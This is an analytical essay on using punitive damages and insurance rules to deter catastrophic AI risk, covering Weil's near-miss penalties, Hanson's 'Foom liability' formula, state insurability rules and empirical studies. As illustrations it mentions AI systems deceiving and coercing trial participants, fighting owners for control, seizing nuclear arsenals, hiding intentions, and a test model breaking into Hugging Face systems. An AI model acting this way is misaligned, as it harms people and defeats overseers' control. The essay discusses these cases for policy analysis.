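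Insurance need not remove this incentive. An insurer covering the company would expect to pay an average of $1 million per leak. If it bases the premium on risk, a precaution that prevents one leak a year will lower the premium by $1 million, the same amount the company would have saved without insurance. A flat premium removes the incentive, but this is equally true for compensatory damages, and hardly anyone wants to ban insurance for those. On this account, punitive damages are only the remainder of what the company should pay for the harm it causes, so there is no special reason to keep them uninsured.

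The economists' argument is weakest in its reliance on premiums. An insurer can check whether a company encrypts its customers' data and offer a discount if it does. It will find it much harder to price the chance that managers will ignore a bad test result in the week before a launch. The argument therefore works well for routine harms that often go undetected, but less well for the conscious recklessness that Wisdom had in mind.

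### Weil's penalties for near misses

Polinsky and Shavell were concerned with harm that never leads to a lawsuit because nobody traces it or bothers to sue. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) extended the reasoning to disasters too large for a lawsuit to compensate. If an AI system killed a million people, the claims would bankrupt the developer and leave most of the damage unpaid, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.

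Weil would charge companies for those disasters in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred of them fall ill. The company that deployed the system can afford to compensate them. Weil wants it to pay for the risk of a larger disaster as well, because when it deployed a system capable of this, it could not have been sure that the failure would stop at a few hundred people.

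The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil's guide to the calculation, is that developers should expect to pay roughly as much in damages as the harm they expect to cause. If only one kind of near miss is possible, the punitive award that achieves this is

D = U × p / q

Here U is the part of the disaster's cost that the developer would never pay, p is the yearly chance of the disaster, and q is the yearly chance of the near miss.

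The developer in the last section had $100 billion and a 1 percent annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so U is $900 billion. Suppose a near miss is an accident in which the developer's agent breaks into a utility's control systems and blacks out one city for a day, causing $1 billion of damage. If such an accident is ten times as likely as the disaster, the award should be a tenth of $900 billion, or $90 billion, which the developer could just about pay.

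The $2 billion precaution that halves the chance of the disaster was worth only $0.5 billion a year to this developer. Suppose it also halves the chance of a near miss, from 10 percent to 5 percent. It then saves the developer another 5 percent of $90 billion, or $4.5 billion a year. The total is $5 billion, which is exactly the precaution's benefit to society, and the developer buys it. (This leaves out the much smaller saving on the near miss's own damage.)

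The award also corrects the developer's decision about whether to deploy the agent. Without the precaution, the developer would expect to pay $9 billion a year in punitive damages and $1 billion for the disaster. The total equals the full $10 billion of expected harm and far exceeds the agent's $3 billion profit.

This depends on near misses being common enough. The rarer they are, the larger each award must be, and the developer can pay at most $100 billion.

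| Near misses per disaster | Award needed | Amount the developer can pay | Yearly value of the precaution to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $450 billion | $100 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 3 | $300 billion | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| 5 | $180 billion | $100 billion | $3 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $90 billion | $5 billion |
| 20 | $45 billion | $45 billion | $5 billion |

If near misses are twice as likely as the disaster, the developer still declines the precaution. If they are three times as likely, it breaks even on the precaution. The full incentive returns once near misses are at least nine times as likely, because the developer then has enough assets to pay the whole award. Near-miss penalties can therefore help even when the developer can't pay them in full.

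In a simpler example from Weil and colleagues, an AI agent causes $50,000 of damage and also creates a 0.001 percent risk of an event that would cause $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm from that risk is $50 million, so the plaintiff receives $50 million in punitive damages on top of the $50,000. That sum is right if every company that runs such a risk has a near miss and is sued. If only one in ten is, the award has to be $500 million, because the other nine will pay nothing.

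#### Which near misses should count

A developer could respond to these penalties by preventing the near misses without making the disaster any less likely. Suppose it blocked its agent from a list of local utilities, which prevented small, visible blackouts but didn't fix the fault that makes the agent break into systems. Halving the near misses would still save the developer $4.5 billion a year in expected awards, and society would be almost as exposed to the disaster as before.

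Weil would make the size of the award depend on elasticity, meaning how much the risk of an uninsurable disaster falls when the developer reduces the risk of a near miss. Courts should identify the most cost-effective step the developer could have taken to prevent the near miss, and ask how far it would also have reduced the risk of disaster. If that step was better containment and would have halved both risks, the elasticity is 1 and the award should be large. If the step would have halved the risk of a near miss but cut the risk of disaster by only 5 percent, the elasticity is 0.1 and the award should be much smaller. The rest of the damages would then have to come from other kinds of accident, where prevention does more to reduce the risk of disaster.

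Weil would also leave out any harm that insurance could pay for. The largest existing policies cover about $10 billion, according to AXRP's interview, but Weil's paper used a limit of $1 trillion. At that limit, the disaster in this example would count as insurable, so the near miss would lead to no award for it, even though the developer could pay only a tenth of the cost. Weil would start with a low limit and raise it for developers that prove they have more cover. This would reward insurance, because in the example each additional $10 billion of cover for the disaster would reduce the near-miss award by $1 billion.

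### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal in a 2023 blog post called "Foom Liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson reasoned that for each such catastrophe there would probably be many accidents that resembled it but stopped short, and proposed a fixed formula for the damages in those cases:

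D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, while M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose in advance. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. One sign is that the owner was negligent in monitoring the AI. The other seven are that the AI was improving itself, intentionally deceived people, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole other people's property.

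In the one-city blackout, H is $1 billion. If lawmakers set M at $100 million and F at 3, and four of the signs were present, the developer would owe $89 billion, close to the award in Weil's scheme. But each additional sign triples the amount owed, so the developer would owe about $30 billion with three signs and about $267 billion with five.

Weil says Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but doubts that it would. Many of the signs are matters of degree, and the formula gives them all the same weight. Lawyers could argue for months about whether an agent that rewrote some of its own instructions was "improving itself", with $60 billion or more depending on the answer. Weil prefers to estimate the risk directly, even roughly, but accepts that a legislature could reasonably impose a better formula if somebody devised one.

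When asked to clarify, Hanson said his rule would apply only if someone had suffered a harm that the developer had a duty to avoid, according to a discussion of *Foom liability*, a response to his post on the forum LessWrong. The response suggests a penalty of very roughly $10 billion for an AI system that seizes apparent control of several nuclear arsenals but is shut down without clearly harming innocent people. Neither Hanson's rule nor ordinary tort law would apply in that case, because there would be no injured person to bring a suit.

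### What insurance would do to a near-miss award

Neither Weil nor Hanson wants to keep these penalties uninsured. Weil and colleagues expect insurers to cover "near miss" liability and think this liability would greatly increase demand for insurance. Hanson argued that companies should have to carry liability insurance when the harm they might cause exceeds their wealth. Weil was still combining the two ideas in early 2026, when a talk listed by Harvard College (2026) paired punitive damages for uninsurable risks with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

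The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would not necessarily bar insurance for near-miss awards. Judge Wisdom limited the decision to intentional or malicious wrongs and conscious disregard for others. He expressly excluded damages for simple negligence, even when a statute calls them punitive, as Alabama's wrongful death law did. Weil wants courts to make near-miss awards without requiring proof of recklessness. A developer that had not been reckless could argue that such an award was a charge for creating risk rather than a punishment, and that insurance should be allowed to cover it.

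Whether insurance would weaken the effect of the $90 billion award depends on the premium. Suppose an insurer covers the whole award for a flat premium of about $9 billion a year, which stays the same whether or not the developer takes the precaution. The precaution no longer saves the developer anything on near misses, so its value falls back to $0.5 billion and the developer doesn't take it. The penalty then costs the developer $9 billion a year without making its agent any safer. It might still deter the developer from deploying the agent, if the insurer charges the premium only when the agent is in use.

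With a risk-based premium, the insurer would charge $9 billion without the precaution and $4.5 billion with it. By taking the precaution, the developer would save $4.5 billion on its premium and $0.5 billion on the disaster. That is the full $5 billion incentive, so banning insurance would add nothing.

No insurer could cover a $90 billion award. Trout estimated that private insurers could provide at most about $20 billion for one company. If the developer bought that much at a flat price, it would still owe $70 billion itself, and the precaution would be worth $4 billion a year, twice its cost. A ban would therefore matter less for the largest penalties than either side suggests, because the developer would pay most of them anyway. It would matter much more for a penalty of $10 billion or $20 billion, which insurers could cover in full.

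Insurance even has an advantage when a penalty would take nearly everything a developer owns. An uninsured developer with $100 billion that paid a $90 billion penalty would have only $10 billion left to lose, which would make it severely judgment-proof. If it stayed in business, the precaution would then be worth about $0.55 billion a year to it, and it would have little reason to keep funding it. Investors or regulators might shut the developer down first, but lawmakers can't count on that. A fully insured developer would still have its $100 billion to lose.

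Weil has another reason to want insurers involved. A penalty deters only people who think they might have to pay it, and some AI researchers do not take catastrophic risk seriously. Weil's example was Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Suppose the developer's managers believe that both the near miss and the disaster are a hundred times less likely than they are. They will value the precaution at $50 million a year instead of $5 billion, however large the uninsured penalty. An insurer with a more accurate view would offer them $4.5 billion off their premium for taking it. But the managers would think the policy wildly overpriced, so this benefit arises only if the law makes them buy it.

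The ban therefore treats punitive damages as deserved punishment, whereas the near-miss proposal treats them as a price for risk. Deserved punishment is a reason to require proof of recklessness and forbid insurance. If damages are a price for risk, there is no need to prove recklessness, and insurance is acceptable as long as the premium tracks the risk. The price view seems more useful for catastrophic AI, where the purpose is to prevent the disaster. The ban is still worth having in cases of conscious recklessness, where premiums are least likely to track the risk.

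### The July 2026 breach as a test case

In July 2026 an OpenAI model being tested got into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). No court has applied anything like Weil's rule to the incident, but it is a useful example for working through how the rule would apply.

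Suppose Hugging Face had sued and proved that investigating and repairing the damage cost it $5 million. A jury following Weil's approach would have to estimate how likely OpenAI's conduct was to cause an uninsurable disaster, given what the company knew or should have known beforehand. If the jury put the chance at 1 in 100,000 and the unpayable part of the disaster's damages at $900 billion, the expected harm would be $9 million. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $900 million. OpenAI would hardly notice paying $9 million, but $900 million would be a serious expense. Honest experts could probably defend either estimate of the risk.

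The jury would then have to consider elasticity. If the best way to prevent the breach was to isolate all dangerous tests more securely, that would also make it harder for a more capable model to escape, and a heavy award would be justified. But OpenAI could also reduce near misses by testing its models less, which would make it more likely to release a dangerous model without knowing it. A court that penalized every testing accident heavily, without considering how the company would prevent the next one, could make the public less safe.

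Whether an insurer could cover a penalty for the breach depends largely on what people inside OpenAI knew. If managers knew that the containment was inadequate and ran the test anyway, a jury could punish them for conscious disregard of others, and the reasoning in McNulty's case would bar an insurer from paying. If nobody at the company had noticed the flaw, a near-miss award would look more like the awards for ordinary carelessness, which Wisdom did not bar insurers from covering.

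### Objections to near-miss penalties

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raised four objections to Weil's proposal. Near-miss awards would be legally unprecedented and perhaps unconstitutional. Accidents that reliably accompany the uninsurable risks might be hard to find. Courts would estimate those risks badly. And the penalties would be such a noisy signal that developers might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Trout preferred a compulsory government scheme that charges each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk it poses.

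#### Constitutional limits

Weil largely accepts that courts will not adopt the proposal on their own. Existing law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of the paper, says that courts would have to change this requirement for every kind of accident, not just those involving AI. Even the strict liability that Weil wants as a foundation looks unlikely. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts would probably not impose it on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. Judges have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's more modest reform either, though it has been available to them since 1998.

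State legislatures could change these rules, but they can't override the federal Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a couple had sued their insurer for bad faith. Utah's supreme court reinstated the jury's punitive award of $145 million, on top of $1 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated due process, and said that few punitive awards would be valid if they were ten or more times the compensation.

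The $50 million award in Weil and colleagues' example is a thousand times the compensation, and in the running example the ratio is 90 to 1. If the Court limited the developer's penalty to nine times the $1 billion of damage, or $9 billion, the precaution would be worth only $0.95 billion a year to the developer, less than half of what it costs.

The limit is somewhat flexible, because the Court also considers harm that might have happened. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's fraud could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and a near-miss award would punish the defendant almost entirely for endangering such people.

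Weil suggests that a statute could address much of the Court's concern by giving developers clear notice of what they might owe. Notice would help with the size of the award, but it doesn't obviously answer the objection about people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might do better to impose a civil fine, payable to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. The constitutional objection is the most serious of those Trout raises, at least in the United States.

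#### Disasters without near misses

Near-miss penalties do nothing about a disaster that comes without warning. An AI system capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it. Weil concedes this and says other policies would have to deal with risks that developers don't expect to show up first in smaller accidents.

Weil points out that the penalties could work even if few near misses happen, because a developer needs only to expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a small accident before a large one. An AI system might also reveal itself early because its goal is narrow, like completing a clinical trial, and getting caught afterward would not interfere with it. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody knows whether near misses are twice or twenty times as likely as disasters, and the penalty's success in the running example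 depends on that ratio.

#### Unreliable estimates

Juries would have to estimate the size of a risk that specialists disagree about enormously. Weil replies that juries already put numbers on pain and suffering, and that their estimates can be noisy as long as they are right on average. They would hear from experts on both sides and choose a figure within the range that a reasonable person could have reached. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil adds that every policy for reducing AI risk relies, at least implicitly, on some estimate of how large the risk is.

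The reply about averages doesn't hold for a developer with limited assets. Suppose half of all juries would award $10 billion for the one-city blackout and the other half $170 billion. The average award is the correct $90 billion. But the developer can't pay more than $100 billion, so on average it pays only $55 billion, and the value of the precaution falls from $5 billion to $3.25 billion. Juries that are right on average would still deter too little, because bankruptcy limits what the developer pays on high awards but not on low ones.

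Trout's worry about lawyers follows from the same uncertainty. If a good legal team can reduce a $170 billion award to $10 billion, a developer may gain more by spending on lawyers than on better containment. Any large liability creates this problem, including ordinary compensation, but it is worse here because the plaintiff has to prove how large a harm that never happened would have been.

#### Hidden near misses

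A developer could also keep its near misses secret. It holds most of the evidence, and a $90 billion award would give it a strong reason to hide them. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, the award should rise to make up for the cases that never reach court. If half of the near misses stayed hidden, the award for each of the others should be $180 billion. The developer can't pay that, and a larger award would give it even more reason to hide the next near miss.

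It could also pay the victim to keep quiet. A utility that lost $1 billion in a blackout might accept $10 billion and sign a confidential settlement. Weil suggests that part of the punitive damages should go to a fund for AI safety, which would make such a settlement easier to reach. If the fund took nine-tenths of the $90 billion, the utility could expect only $9 billion in punitive damages from a trial, and both sides could gain by settling at the fund's expense.

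Weil's elasticity condition doesn't help when a developer hides an accident, because a court can apply it only to accidents it knows about. Insurance might help a little, since a developer that was already fully insured would lose less by admitting to an accident, though it would still expect a higher premium the next year. Otherwise the scheme depends on duties to report incidents, and on penalties large enough to deter developers from breaking them. California's frontier AI act caps its fines at $1 million, so a developer that hid an accident would risk a comparatively small fine for the chance of avoiding a $90 billion award.

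## What places with different rules on insuring punitive damages show

American states have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether a company may insure against punitive damages. About half allow it and about a third forbid it. If this insurance makes companies careless, those that can't buy it should have fewer accidents. No study appears to have tested that directly, and companies have so many ways around the bans that the difference could be small even if the theory is right.

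### How the states divide

TransRe, a large reinsurer, surveyed every state's rules on insuring punitive damages in *Punitive Damages, Extra Contractual Obligations, and Losses In Excess of Policy Limits* (2023).

| Rule on insuring punitive damages | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 26 | Delaware, Georgia, Tennessee, Virginia |
| Forbidden | 17 | California, Florida, Illinois, New York |
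| Probably forbidden | 2 | Indiana, South Dakota |
| Unsettled | 2 | North Dakota, Texas |
| State has no general punitive damages | 3 | Michigan, Nebraska, Washington |

Other surveys differ slightly. Wilson Elser (2018), a law firm, classed Connecticut as "depends", while TransRe lists it as forbidding the cover. Chubb (2017), an insurer that sells punitive damages policies from Bermuda, counted only about 23 states that allow the cover. The surveys disagree partly because many states' highest courts have never ruled on the question, so lawyers have to guess from lower courts' decisions.

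TransRe's table also leaves out the exception that Wisdom accepted for employers that took no part in an employee's wrong. Lewis Brisbois' *The Standards for & Insurability of Punitive Damages Awards* reports that many states that forbid insurance for direct awards, which punish a company's own misconduct, allow it for vicarious awards, which make an employer liable for an employee's. The insurance broker Newfront's *Navigating Punitive Damages* counts 26 states that generally allow insurance for direct awards, eight that allow it only for vicarious ones, and 11 where the damages are uninsurable or the law is unclear. The insurance scholar Baker wrote in *Reconsidering Insurance for Punitive Damages* (1998) that every state permitted insurance for vicarious awards.

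This exception rarely helps a corporation in California. Under the state's civil code, an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's act only if an officer, director or managing agent authorized or approved the act, knowingly employed an unfit person, or was personally guilty of the misconduct. An AI developer that owed punitive damages under California law would therefore usually owe them for its own leaders' conduct, and it can't insure against those damages.

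Several states limit punitive awards, and these limits can matter more than the insurance rule. Virginia allows insuring punitive damages but caps them at $350,000, according to TransRe. California forbids insuring them and has no cap. A Virginia jury could not make a developer pay the $10 billion penalty in the earlier example, however reckless the launch.

### Courts that allowed the insurance and courts that refused

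Two years after the Fifth Circuit decided McNulty's case, Tennessee's supreme court reached the opposite result in *Lazenby v. Universal Underwriters* (1964), another car accident case. Like Judge Gewin, the court doubted that losing insurance cover would stop dangerous drivers when criminal penalties had not. It also thought that if a policy promised to pay all the damages policyholders owed, ordinary policyholders would expect that to include punitive damages.

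Tennessee's argument about deterrence also weakens the case for punitive damages themselves. If they don't change anyone's behavior, a court has little reason to award them for deterrence, whether or not they are insured. Baker opposes the bans but declines to rely on *Lazenby* for this reason, and says courts that hold this view should deal with punitive damages directly.

Delaware's supreme court gave a better reason in *Whalen v. On-Deck* (1986). It held that the state's public policy didn't prohibit insuring punitive damages, partly because an insured wrongdoer may still face higher premiums, difficulty getting cover again, and an award above its policy limit. A developer with $300 million of cover that owed a $10 billion penalty would still have to pay $9.7 billion itself.

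California's supreme court applied the opposite view strictly in *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999). A truck's windshield had come out in a crash in Colorado, and the driver, who was badly hurt, sued the company that installed it. He offered to settle for $1.5 million, the limit of the company's insurance policy. The insurer, Transamerica, refused, and a jury awarded $5.1 million in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages. PPG, which had taken over the installer, argued that Transamerica should pay the $1 million because a reasonable settlement would have avoided it. The court assumed that Transamerica had been wrong to reject the offer but still ruled against PPG, because California's policy forbade shifting the punishment away from the wrongdoer.

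Under this decision, an insurer that refuses a victim's settlement offer puts the developer's money at risk as well as its own, because the developer alone must pay any punitive damages that a jury adds.

New York applied its ban on insuring punitive damages to an Illinois award in *Home Insurance v. American Home Products* (1990). An Illinois jury had awarded $9.2 million in compensation and $13 million in punitive damages for brain damage that a drug caused in a child. New York's highest court held that the state's public policy prevented the drug's manufacturer from passing the $13 million to its insurer. Whether a company has cover therefore depends on which state's law governs its insurance policy, even if the trial takes place elsewhere.

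Texas took a narrower approach in *Fairfield Insurance v. Stephens Martin Paving* (2008), in which a dead worker's family sought exemplary damages from his employer for gross negligence. The Texas Supreme Court allowed the employer's insurance to cover those damages, relying heavily on the state's rules for workers' compensation policies. It discussed other kinds of insurance but did not decide whether they could cover such damages. Texas lawyers had already been arguing over how serious misconduct had to be to rule out coverage. Thompson Coe's *Insurability of Punitive Damages* argued that the case for allowing insurance stopped being valid in the 1990s, when the court made gross negligence harder to prove. On that view, a defendant found grossly negligent under the new standard had behaved too badly for any insurer to pay.

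### Which rule would apply to an AI developer

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations with headquarters in San Francisco. Delaware allows insurance for punitive damages and California forbids it, but being incorporated in Delaware doesn't guarantee that a company will get the benefit of Delaware's rule.

Incorporating in a state that allows such insurance helps most with coverage for directors and officers. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), an insurer refused to cover a settlement over alleged fraud at Dole Food, which was based in California but incorporated in Delaware. The insurer argued for applying California law, which forbids insurance for willful wrongs. Delaware's supreme court applied Delaware law and allowed the coverage, because the duties of Dole's directors and officers came from Delaware law.

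A policy covering injuries from a company's products or operations is different. In a 2017 case about the chemical company Chemtura, the same court had applied New York law to liability policies covering pollution at many sites because the company that bought them had been based in New York, and it gave little weight to incorporation in Delaware. By that reasoning, California law, including its ban, would probably govern a San Francisco developer's liability policy unless the policy specified another state's law.

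Where a lawsuit over coverage is filed could also matter. A developer would want to sue in Delaware, its insurer would want to sue in California, and whoever filed first might have an advantage.

### Ways around a ban

#### Choosing a friendlier law

Bailey (2008), in *Insuring Uninsurable Punitive Damages*, describes policies that define covered losses to include punitive damages. But TransRe points out that such wording cannot override a state's ban.

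Insurers therefore often add a clause that applies the law of whichever connected state allows the cover. TransRe lists the usual choices as the place of the wrongdoing, the place of incorporation and the place where the insurer issued the policy. A San Francisco developer incorporated in Delaware would choose Delaware law.

Newfront describes these clauses as untested. A California court might refuse to apply one, since California judges generally disregard a choice of law that conflicts with fundamental California policy when the state has the greater interest in the dispute. The clause would be much safer if the insurer simply honored it because it wanted to keep its customers.

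#### Buying cover offshore

Bermuda insurers began selling "puni-wrap" policies in the mid-1980s, according to Swiss Re's *Navigate the maze of punitive damages insurance options*. A puni-wrap is a separate policy that pays punitive damages when a company's American policy would have covered them if state law allowed. American state regulators have no authority over the insurer, and the contracts commonly require arbitration abroad, so an American judge may never consider whether the cover violates public policy. Newfront puts the price at 10 to 15 percent of the American policy's premium.

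The wrap adds less cover than it may seem to, because the two policies share one limit. Suppose a developer has the $300 million policy and $10 million deductible from the first example, and buys a wrap. A California jury awards $200 million in compensation and $400 million in punitive damages. The American insurer pays $190 million of the compensation. That leaves $110 million of the shared limit for the wrap to pay toward the punitive damages, and the developer must pay the other $290 million of them itself.

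According to TransRe, the wrap also pays only after the developer has paid the punitive damages, so a developer that can't afford a penalty can't collect the insurance for it. TransRe says these policies almost never pay out because they cover only final judgments after all appeals, not settlements. They could still affect behavior, since managers make decisions before they know whether a case will settle. But if releasing the agent raises the chance of a $10 billion penalty by 5 percentage points, $110 million of cover would lower the expected cost of release only from $500 million to $494.5 million.

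#### Settling the case as compensation

The most important way around a ban on insuring punitive damages is to settle, which needs no special policy. About 95 percent of claims settle before a verdict, according to TransRe, and the parties normally agree on one sum without saying how much of it is for punitive damages. If they call it all compensation, the ordinary insurer can pay it.

Both sides have reasons to do this besides the insurance. Victims of physical injury pay income tax on punitive damages but not on compensation. Some states also take a share of punitive awards, which the parties avoid by settling, according to an article by the insurer Markel. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Checks and Balances on Punitive Damages* reports that New York once had such a rule, which raised so little money that a legal newspaper suspected parties of removing the punitive part when they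 settled after a verdict.

Missouri forbids insuring punitive damages and takes half of any punitive award. Suppose a Missouri plaintiff expects to win $100 million in compensation for physical injuries and $20 million in punitive damages. After the state took its half, the plaintiff would keep $110 million, less tax on the $10 million in punitive damages. A settlement of $112 million, all described as compensation, would leave the plaintiff at least $2 million better off, and the defendant would avoid a $20 million penalty that it could not insure.

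The insurer would then pay $12 million more than the $100 million it expected to owe. It might agree to keep a good customer, or because a jury angry enough to punish the defendant might also be generous with compensation. It would also worry that the defendant might sue it for refusing a reasonable offer. Baker interviewed personal injury lawyers in Florida, which forbids insurance for direct punitive damages, and found that insurers there did pay for punitive claims when they settled. A ban mostly lets the insurer choose whether to pay. If the insurer pays, neither the defendant nor the victim has any reason to object, and nobody else can sue.

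Punitive damages are threatened in many more cases than they are awarded. *Punitive Damage Effects on Post-Loss Bargaining and Settlement* (Eckles 2010) cites a Texas Department of Insurance study of claims closed from 1990 to 1993. The threat affected 10.6 percent of them, and the punitive part averaged $126,190. Insurers could have absorbed much of that money whether or not punitive damages were insurable.

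The ways around bans also complicate a traditional economic argument for them. Sharkey (2005), in *Revisiting the Noninsurable Costs of Accidents*, reconsidered the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea that some charges for causing accidents should be noninsurable so that people feel them. This works only if the wrongdoer pays the charge, but in the United States, plaintiffs often use the threat of punitive damages to negotiate a settlement that an insurer pays.

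### Do insurers already exclude the worst conduct?

Baker concluded that banning insurance for punitive damages makes little practical difference, partly because of settlements and partly because insurers already refuse to cover some of the people most likely to owe such damages. For example, car insurers in the ordinary market turn away drivers with drunk-driving convictions, who then have to buy policies with much lower limits.

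Standard liability policies also exclude injuries that the policyholder expected or intended. Courts differ on the details, but the exclusion generally applies when the policyholder knew, or should have known, that harm was very likely. It removes cover for compensation as well as punitive damages, so a deliberate wrongdoer whose insurer relies on it may have to pay more than under a ban on insuring punitive damages alone.

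The exclusion works well for someone who attacks a neighbor but badly for a developer that risks a rare disaster. In the earlier example, managers release an agent early and add 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident. That may be reckless enough for punitive damages, but the managers don't expect the accident, since it probably won't happen. The exclusion is even less likely to cover a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Baker acknowledges that a ban on insuring punitive damages matters only when the conduct deserves punishment but the harm was not intended. Most catastrophic AI accidents would probably fit that description.

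Baker's general argument about incentives still holds. Insurers lose money when customers take more risks, so they have reason to restrict cover themselves. They rejected a standard exclusion for punitive damages in ordinary policies because it would have been hard to sell, but Baker believed such exclusions were more common in policies that cover larger losses. An AI developer seeking several hundred million dollars of cover would need those larger policies, and might find that insurers had themselves excluded punitive damages.

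### Bans on insuring fines in other countries

English courts rarely award exemplary damages, reserving them mainly for oppressive conduct by officials and for wrongs that the defendant calculated would be profitable even after paying compensation. In *Lancashire County Council v Municipal Mutual Insurance* (1996), the Court of Appeal held that a public authority could insure against exemplary damages for misconduct by police officers for whom it was responsible. The following year, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended that the law permit insurance for these damages.

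England is much stricter about regulatory fines in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority forbids the firms it regulates to buy, claim on or pay out under insurance against its fines. A bank therefore can't get around the ban with a policy from Bermuda, because claiming on that policy would also break the rules. The bank may still insure the cost of defending itself.

New Zealand takes a similar approach to workplace safety. Its Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 makes insurance against fines under the act void, and makes selling it an offense with a penalty of up to NZ$250,000 for a company. Employers may still insure the reparation a court orders them to pay an injured worker. With that insurance, the worker is compensated even if the employer is short of money, but the employer must still pay the fine itself.

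Several Australian states have followed. New South Wales banned insurance for workplace-safety fines in 2020, Victoria in 2021 and Western Australia in 2022. One influence was a South Australian case in which an insurer paid most of a company's fine for a worker's death. The magistrate complained that the insurance undermined the sentence. A national review of safety laws then recommended a ban.

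These bans are harder to avoid than the American ones. An American court usually declines to enforce the insurance contract, but an insurer that wants to pay still can. In New South Wales, it is an offense to provide the insurance or take the benefit of it. A fine is also harder to disguise as compensation, because the prosecutor is a public body with no interest in relabeling it. A legislature that turned near-miss penalties into civil fines could copy this model and have a realistic chance of keeping them uninsured.

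### Evidence from accident rates and premiums

*The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi 1998), the best-known study of punitive damages and safety, compared the four states that did not permit punitive damages with the states that did. It reports no evidence of a significant deterrent effect on any of its measures, which included chemical accidents and spills, toxic releases, deaths from medical errors, other accidental deaths and insurance premiums. Whether companies should be able to insure punitive damages is a different question.

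If punitive damages have no effect on safety, insuring them can't do much harm. This is the strongest argument against the bans from American data, but the evidence is indirect, and the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Theodore Eisenberg, who studied court data at Cornell, argued in a reply that the comparison was poorly suited to finding one. Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* likewise warns that the result may reflect the limits of the data. The philosopher David Luban objected instead that accident rates don't measure retribution.

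A rough calculation shows why four states are too few. Suppose accident rates vary among states for unrelated reasons, such as their mix of industries, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The typical random error when comparing the averages of two groups, containing n₁ and n₂ states, is

20% × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With four states in one group and 46 in the other, the random error is about 10 percent. Researchers usually call an effect significant only if it is about twice the random error, so punitive damages would have to change accident rates by more than 20 percent to be detected. An effect of 5 to 9 percent, which Akey and Appel found among polluters, would be too small to detect here. Adjusting for states' industries and populations would reduce the error, but with only four states in one group it would still be large.

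By the same calculation, a study of insurability could detect a smaller effect, because the two groups are closer in size. Comparing the 26 states that allow insurance of punitive damages with the 17 that forbid it would give an error of about 6 percent, so an effect of about 12 percent would be detectable. But any effect of insurability is probably smaller than the effect of punitive damages as a whole.

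In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Rubin and Shepherd tracked accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, as states changed their liability laws between 1981 and 2000. States that began to require stronger evidence for punitive damages tended to have fewer deaths afterward. One possible explanation is that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people bought more of them.

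This result is evidence that larger or more frequent penalties don't always make people safer. It is weaker evidence about AI, because many of the companies Rubin and Shepherd had in mind sell protection from other dangers. The effect of the stricter evidence rule is also hard to separate from the effects of the other reforms, since legislatures often pass several at once.

The study closest to the question of insurability is *Damages Caps, Insurability, and the Performance of Medical Malpractice Insurance*, in which Viscusi and Born used the financial records that insurers filed with American regulators from 1984 to 1991. They looked separately at states that limited punitive damages, states that did not allow them, and states that did not allow insurance for them. All three rules affected the medical malpractice insurance market, though limits on compensation for pain and suffering had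 the largest effect.

Insurance results don't show whether patients were safer. An insurer that no longer has to pay punitive damages will have lower losses even if doctors make just as many mistakes. *The Effects Of Tort Reform On Medical Malpractice Insurers' Ultimate Losses* makes the same point about liability reforms generally, warning that the savings may come largely from smaller payments to injured patients. Still, Viscusi and Born's finding suggests that the bans have some financial effect despite all the ways around them, which is a reason to doubt Baker's view that the bans hardly matter.

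#### Why comparing awards is misleading

The size of punitive awards is an even less reliable guide. Chubb looked at awards in 2001 from 45 counties in 21 states, leaving out states where the law was undecided. More than 93 percent of the money awarded came from states that restrict insurance for punitive damages. Those states include California and New York, which have large economies and many lawsuits, so the figure doesn't show that juries punish more heavily when they know the defendant will pay, or that the bans fail to prevent misconduct.

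A more recent list from TransRe, which gives the punitive part of ten very large verdicts from 2022, points the other way. Two of the entries involve Texas, where the law is unsettled. The other eight awards total about $2.8 billion, and 62 percent of that money came from states that allow punitive damages to be insured. Nearly all of those states' share was a single $1.7 billion award against Ford in Georgia, which an appeals court later overturned. Without it, their share falls to under 3 percent. Punitive awards are so rare and vary so much in size that one verdict can reverse the result.

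#### What a better study would compare

A study that simply compared accidents in California and Delaware would also miss the effect of California's ban on national companies' behavior. An AI developer sells the same agent in every state, so if the ban led it to improve containment, accidents would fall in Delaware too, and the study would find no difference between the two states.

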